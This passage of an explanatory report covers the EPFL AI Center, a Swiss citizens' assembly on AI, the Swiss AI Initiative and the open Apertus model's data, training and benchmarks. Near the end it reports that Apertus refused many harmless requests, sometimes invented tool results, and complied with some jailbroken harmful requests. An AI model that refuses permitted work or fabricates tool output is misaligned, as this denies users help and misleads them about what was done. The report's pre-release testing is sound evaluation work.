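That survey was the first stage of a citizens' assembly, in which a group of residents chosen partly by lot learns about a subject, debates it and makes recommendations. The Center organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such assemblies, designed and ran it. The Center and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz paid for it.

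The EPFL AI Center's final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), describes how the organisers chose the assembly's members. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over. Of these people, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members by a weighted lottery, which adjusted each volunteer's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

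The weighting modestly improved the political balance. People who placed themselves clearly on the right made up 11 per cent of all respondents, 7 per cent of the volunteers and 8 per cent of the final group. The weighting could not correct for everything, because only about one in 40 of the people contacted had volunteered, and those who did were probably more interested in AI or politics than those who did not.

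The members met over two weekends in November 2025 and chose the issues themselves rather than answering a set question. On the first weekend, they heard from Salathé, two members of the Swiss parliament and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and identified eight groups of issues. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five, set objectives for each and drafted proposals, voting where they disagreed. They approved the final wording as it appeared on a large screen.

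The members made 20 proposals, some for society at large and others for policymakers. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime.

One of the assembly's proposals called for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL, ETH Zurich and Apertus among the examples. This would benefit EPFL, which organised the assembly and whose professor had introduced the members to AI and discussed open models and Swiss projects with them. Members also viewed AI more favourably by the end. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is reassuring about how the staff behaved, but people new to a subject can't easily notice which arguments a speaker has left out. A future assembly could address this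 by having an outside group choose the experts.

The survey also found more concern about losing control of AI than the Center's summary conveys. Some 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 65 per cent for privacy and 59 per cent for job losses. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, the article that presented the results, includes privacy and jobs in its list of fears but omits loss of control. It does report that 40 per cent chose preventing uncontrolled AI as one of their two political priorities. The assembly's members called for limits on autonomous decisions by AI, but none of their proposals deals specifically with loss of control.

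No authority appears to have promised to respond to the proposals. The Center published them in February 2026 as a basis for further discussion, and it plans to spread them and explore how they could inform future debates. Salathé, whom the Center still called its co-director when it presented the report, hopes to extend the process to all of Switzerland's language regions.

The Center also produces a podcast, *Inside AI*, with conversations about the subject.

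### The Geneva AI Initiative

The Center and the Swiss Data Science Center run the Geneva AI Initiative for non-governmental and international organisations based in Geneva. The first round had free places for up to 25 organisations, which chose the problems they wanted to work on. The call for applications, EPFL AI Center's *Geneva AI Initiative*, lists humanitarian aid, human rights and public health among the suggested fields.

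Each organisation sent one employee, who didn't need a technical background, to a four-day course in January 2026. An expert then spent an hour or two helping each participant define a possible use of AI. Participants presented their ideas at a private AMLD workshop in February. They could also get another five to ten hours of help with a full proposal, due by 30 April.

A committee was to select the projects by 31 May 2026. The grants would last up to 12 months and could pay for staff, equipment and data, but not for the main applicant's salary. Every project needed a partner with AI expertise. The call did not give the size of the grants, and the Center does not seem to have announced the winning projects.

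## How does it work with the ETH AI Center, and what have they built?

The EPFL AI Center and the ETH AI Center are separate bodies with their own staff and local programmes, but together they lead the Swiss AI Initiative, which gives researchers time on a national supercomputer. Its main product is Apertus, a language model with public training data and code. Apertus follows instructions well and can translate into Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, but it trails the best open models in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

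### Two separate centres

The ETH AI Center is three years older than the EPFL AI Center. It opened in October 2020 with 29 core professors from seven departments, according to ELLIS's *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020). Andreas Krause, a professor of machine learning, was its chairman. Alexander Ilic, an entrepreneur who had headed the Swiss branch of the technology company Magic Leap, became executive director.

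Both centres offer fellowships, work with companies and support startups, but they organise their members differently. In Zurich, core members specialise in AI and supervise the centre's fellows, while associate members can come from any ETH department, another institution or a company. The EPFL list does not separate core and associate members. The figure of 29 covers only Zurich's founding core group, so it cannot be used to compare the two centres' sizes today.

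### From the Swiss AI Initiative to a national institute

ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023, a few weeks after the Center opened, to build large open models for language and for fields such as medicine, robotics and climate science. The programme began with 10 million GPU hours on Alps, the supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. A GPU hour is one hour of computing on one GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models. EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024) compares the total to a single GPU running for over 1,100 years. Alps has about 10,000 GPUs, so the whole machine could do the same work in about six weeks.

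In October 2024 the two universities founded the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), which now runs the Initiative but did not replace the two centres. The ETH Board allocated CHF 20 million to the Initiative for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The universities and outside partners provide additional funding.

The ETH Board credited SNAI with "over 70" AI-focused professors at institutions across Switzerland. The Center now has over 110 professors, all at EPFL, including professors of other subjects who use AI. Some people belong to both groups, so adding the figures would count them twice.

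### Who decides

A steering committee sets the Initiative's direction and allocates its resources. ETH Zurich and EPFL have equal voting power on it, according to the Swiss AI Initiative. In July 2026, ETH Zurich's voting members were Krause, Ana Klimovic and Siddhartha Mishra, and EPFL's were Frossard, Jaggi and Bosselut. Joost VandeVondele of CSCS, which is part of ETH Zurich, was a non-voting observer.

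Five of the six voting members, all but Klimovic, are also academic leads of projects on *All Projects*, the Swiss AI Initiative's list of work that has received computing time. This is hard to avoid in a small country, where the people best able to judge a proposal often have one of their own. If the committee already has a rule that members sit out decisions on their own projects, that rule would be worth publishing.

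SNAI's daily management has changed since it began. Its first executive co-directors were Ilic and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche, the executive directors of the two centres. Schwiderski-Grosche therefore already held the EPFL post in October 2024, and the job notice of January 2026 was probably for her successor. By July 2026 the Initiative's executive committee was Ilic and EPFL's Martin Rajman. The Initiative's website lists Rajman at the ETH AI Center, probably by mistake, since both technical reports on Apertus list him at EPFL. There seems to have been no announcement about whether Amina Chebira, the Center's executive director since October, will have a role in SNAI.

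### How researchers get computing time

The Initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours in 2026, according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Teams that want more than 500,000 GPU hours, about two days of the whole machine, must apply through a twice-yearly call for large grants. The fourth call opened on 3 August 2026, and applicants had to declare their intent by 24 August and submit full proposals by 14 September. The projects last a year.

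Teams can apply at any time for smaller grants, which last six months. Researchers from other countries can join a large project if at least one key participant works in the ETH Domain. For a small grant, a key participant from any Swiss academic institution is enough. All teams must aim to produce something open that others can use, such as a model or a dataset.

The Initiative lists 17 projects, on subjects including weather, radiology, surgery and quantum physics. Two are clearly about safety. COMPL-AI++, led by Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, is a framework for testing the safety and legal compliance of language models, and Robert West's project is about "raising" models with good values.

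Sabine Süsstrunk, president of the Swiss Science Council, which advises the federal government, thinks Switzerland's AI infrastructure is too fragmented. In an interview with ICTjournal, *Sabine Süsstrunk, Conseil suisse de la science et EPFL* (2026), she argued that universities duplicate each other's work when each builds its own computing facilities. In her view, the systems need to be compatible as well as coordinated, so that a researcher who outgrows a local system in Geneva can move to Alps without rewriting the project's whole software environment. She also called for a simpler point of access and specialists who can help historians, for example, turn a research question into technical requirements.

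The Initiative addresses only part of this problem. It gives researchers throughout Switzerland a way to use Alps, but Süsstrunk says that most of them don't need to start with such a powerful machine and lack access to a mid-sized one. Süsstrunk is also dean of EPFL's School of Computer and Communication Sciences, where Jaggi and Bosselut are professors. She knows the subject well, but her school could benefit from more spending on shared infrastructure.

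### Apertus and the meaning of "fully open"

EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released Apertus (Latin for "open") in September 2025. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich leads the project with Jaggi and Bosselut. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, CSCS and the ETH Board funded the project, with contributions from partners such as Swisscom.

The Apertus team publishes its model's weights, data sources, code and training methods, and the principles that guide the model's behaviour. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and adapt the model. Many companies release models with "open weights" but usually keep the training data to themselves, so outsiders can't check what the model learned from or repeat the training.

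Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (another word for weights). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe the larger one as the first fully open model of its scale. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it non-English. Apertus does not work well in all of these languages. Its later training for conversation covered 149 languages, and nobody has measured its quality in most of the rarer ones.

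### Opt-outs, personal data and memorised text

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to collect. AI developers often train on old copies of the web, made before many owners had thought about AI. The Apertus team checked which sites had opted out by January 2025 and removed their pages from the older copies. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text.

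This was harder with the images and audio that the team added in 2026. Some image collections record only where a file was stored, not the page it came from, so the team could not tell whether the page's owner had opted out. According to the technical report on Apertus 1.5 (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), keeping only images from sites known to permit their use would have removed about 96 per cent of one large collection. The team instead excluded images from sites known to have opted out, which removed about 2 per cent. For harmful or private content in images and audio, it mostly relied on the filtering that each dataset's publishers had already done.

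The team also tried to stop Apertus from memorising texts and repeating them word for word. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of a text in turn and learns from every prediction. The team used a variant of the "Goldfish loss", which ignores the predictions for a random subset of tokens. This leaves gaps in what the model learns of a passage, so it tends to make mistakes when reciting it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method suppressed exact recall even of texts repeated 128 times in training. It does not prevent a model from paraphrasing a text or repeating a fact about someone.

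The project has become more cautious about its legal claims. In June 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative's web page *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* described Apertus as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" under the heading "Compliant at Scale". By November, the heading on its page *Open weights, open data, open science* was "Responsible at Scale", and the reference to the Act was gone. Xu and colleagues state that they do not claim their practices satisfy the law.

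AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by an outside AI accountability research group in Dublin, covers the public summary of training data that the team wrote on the EU's template. The summary as a whole scored 87 out of 100 for transparency, but its general information section scored only 48 for clarity.

### The charter

A published charter sets out the principles that guide Apertus's behaviour. For version 1.5, the team added a short final stage of training based on this charter. Apertus answered each prompt, and a second model compared the answer with the charter and suggested improvements. The team then calculated how these suggestions would change the probability of each word in the answer, and trained Apertus towards the new probabilities without showing it the suggestions.

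This stage raised the smaller model's score from 57 to 67 per cent on the team's own test of how well a model follows the charter. The larger model scored 72 per cent without the stage, which the team left out because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, the team traced that problem to an inconsistent software setting.

The second model was Qwen3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Apertus is fully open, but it learned some of its behaviour from Qwen, whose training outsiders cannot inspect in the same way. Anyone can still read the charter and the instructions that Qwen received.

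### How good is Apertus 1.5?

EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). It is a further-trained version of the first model. It accepts images and audio but replies only in text, and it handles up to 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Users can switch on a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The main training runs took about 2 million GPU hours. The team halved the planned training of the larger model to free computing time for the next Apertus project.

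The table gives some of Xu and colleagues' results, in per cent, for the larger model without thinking mode. OLMo 3.1 and K2-V2 are also fully open, while Google's Gemma 4 has open weights.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | K2-V2 (70B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.9 |
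| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 92.0 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved on all six tests, but Gemma 4 beat it on every one with less than half as many parameters. Gemma even did better on questions about Switzerland. The smaller Apertus compares more favourably with models of its own size. Of the seven the team tested, it was the best at following instructions, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Thinking mode helped with mathematics, but even with it on, the smaller Apertus scored 24 per cent on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 69 per cent for a fully open OLMo model of similar size.

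Apertus also makes many factual mistakes. On a test of short questions about real people, places and things, the smaller model gave false answers to 72 per cent of the questions and the larger one to 60 per cent, up from 54 per cent in the first version. Both have become much better at recognising questions about things that don't exist.

Its clearest advantage is in Romansh. Bilingual raters, who didn't know which model produced each translation, gave the smaller Apertus 77 out of 100 for translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. The first version got 52, and two competing European models got 4 and 0. The raters came from the researchers' own circles, and the comparison did not include Gemma. Translations into two Swiss German dialects were still poor, scoring 34 and 28.

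Schlag says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about giving organisations something trustworthy to build on. This is a reasonable aim for a publicly funded project. But organisations can also build on Gemma or Qwen, so Apertus's openness or language coverage has to make up for its weaker results.

### Who uses it

The Canton of Ticino uses a version of Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. The Basel news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on local hardware to prepare political news for its daily newsletter. According to the EPFL AI Center, Bajour's journalists can also search years of cantonal parliament transcripts to find politicians who have contradicted themselves. Other open models could also run locally, but Bajour's editor Samuel Hufschmid said the newsroom valued knowing what it was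 building on.

Proton, a Swiss privacy company, added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant Lumo in September 2026. According to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), Lumo has tens of millions of users, who can choose to send the Apertus team anonymised feedback on its answers. Commercial developers have long relied on such feedback, but the team had never had any from a product in everyday use.

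Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, although some early users had called it "unusable". Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one organisation can download a model many times and one copy can serve thousands of people.

### Does openness make it trustworthy?

Openness lets other people check the developers' claims. Fifteen organisations tested whether version 1.5 was ready for use before its release. One, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model sometimes invented the result of a tool, such as a search, instead of waiting for the real one. The developers corrected the setting that caused this. Such tests need only the weights, but full openness also lets researchers search the training data for a particular source, or compare saved versions of the model to see when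 a harmful behaviour first appeared.

However, full access to a model and its training data doesn't guarantee that people can explain its behavior. Apertus 1.5 sometimes generates text saying that another company made it, especially in less common languages. The team searched the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that would teach the model to do this. It suspects that training on text written by other AI models had this effect in some subtler way, but it has not found the cause.

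Openness does not make a model resist misuse either. In a standard test with harmful requests, some disguised by jailbreaks, the smaller Apertus complied 27 per cent of the time and the larger one 29 per cent. Qwen3.5, which is less open, complied less than 2 per cent of the time. Apertus also refuses many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The most serious problem is that nobody can recall Apertus's weights once people have downloaded them. Users must accept an acceptable use policy before downloading, but anyone with some technical skill can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The team therefore made versions without refusals and tested whether they could help with weapons, cyberattacks or child abuse. A serious enough finding would block a release. The team keeps the test criteria private because they could help criminals.

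This approach is sensible, but it depends on Apertus being fairly weak. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against malicious use is the model's limited capability, not its alignment. The team plans to release more capable versions over the coming years, and each one will weaken that defence.
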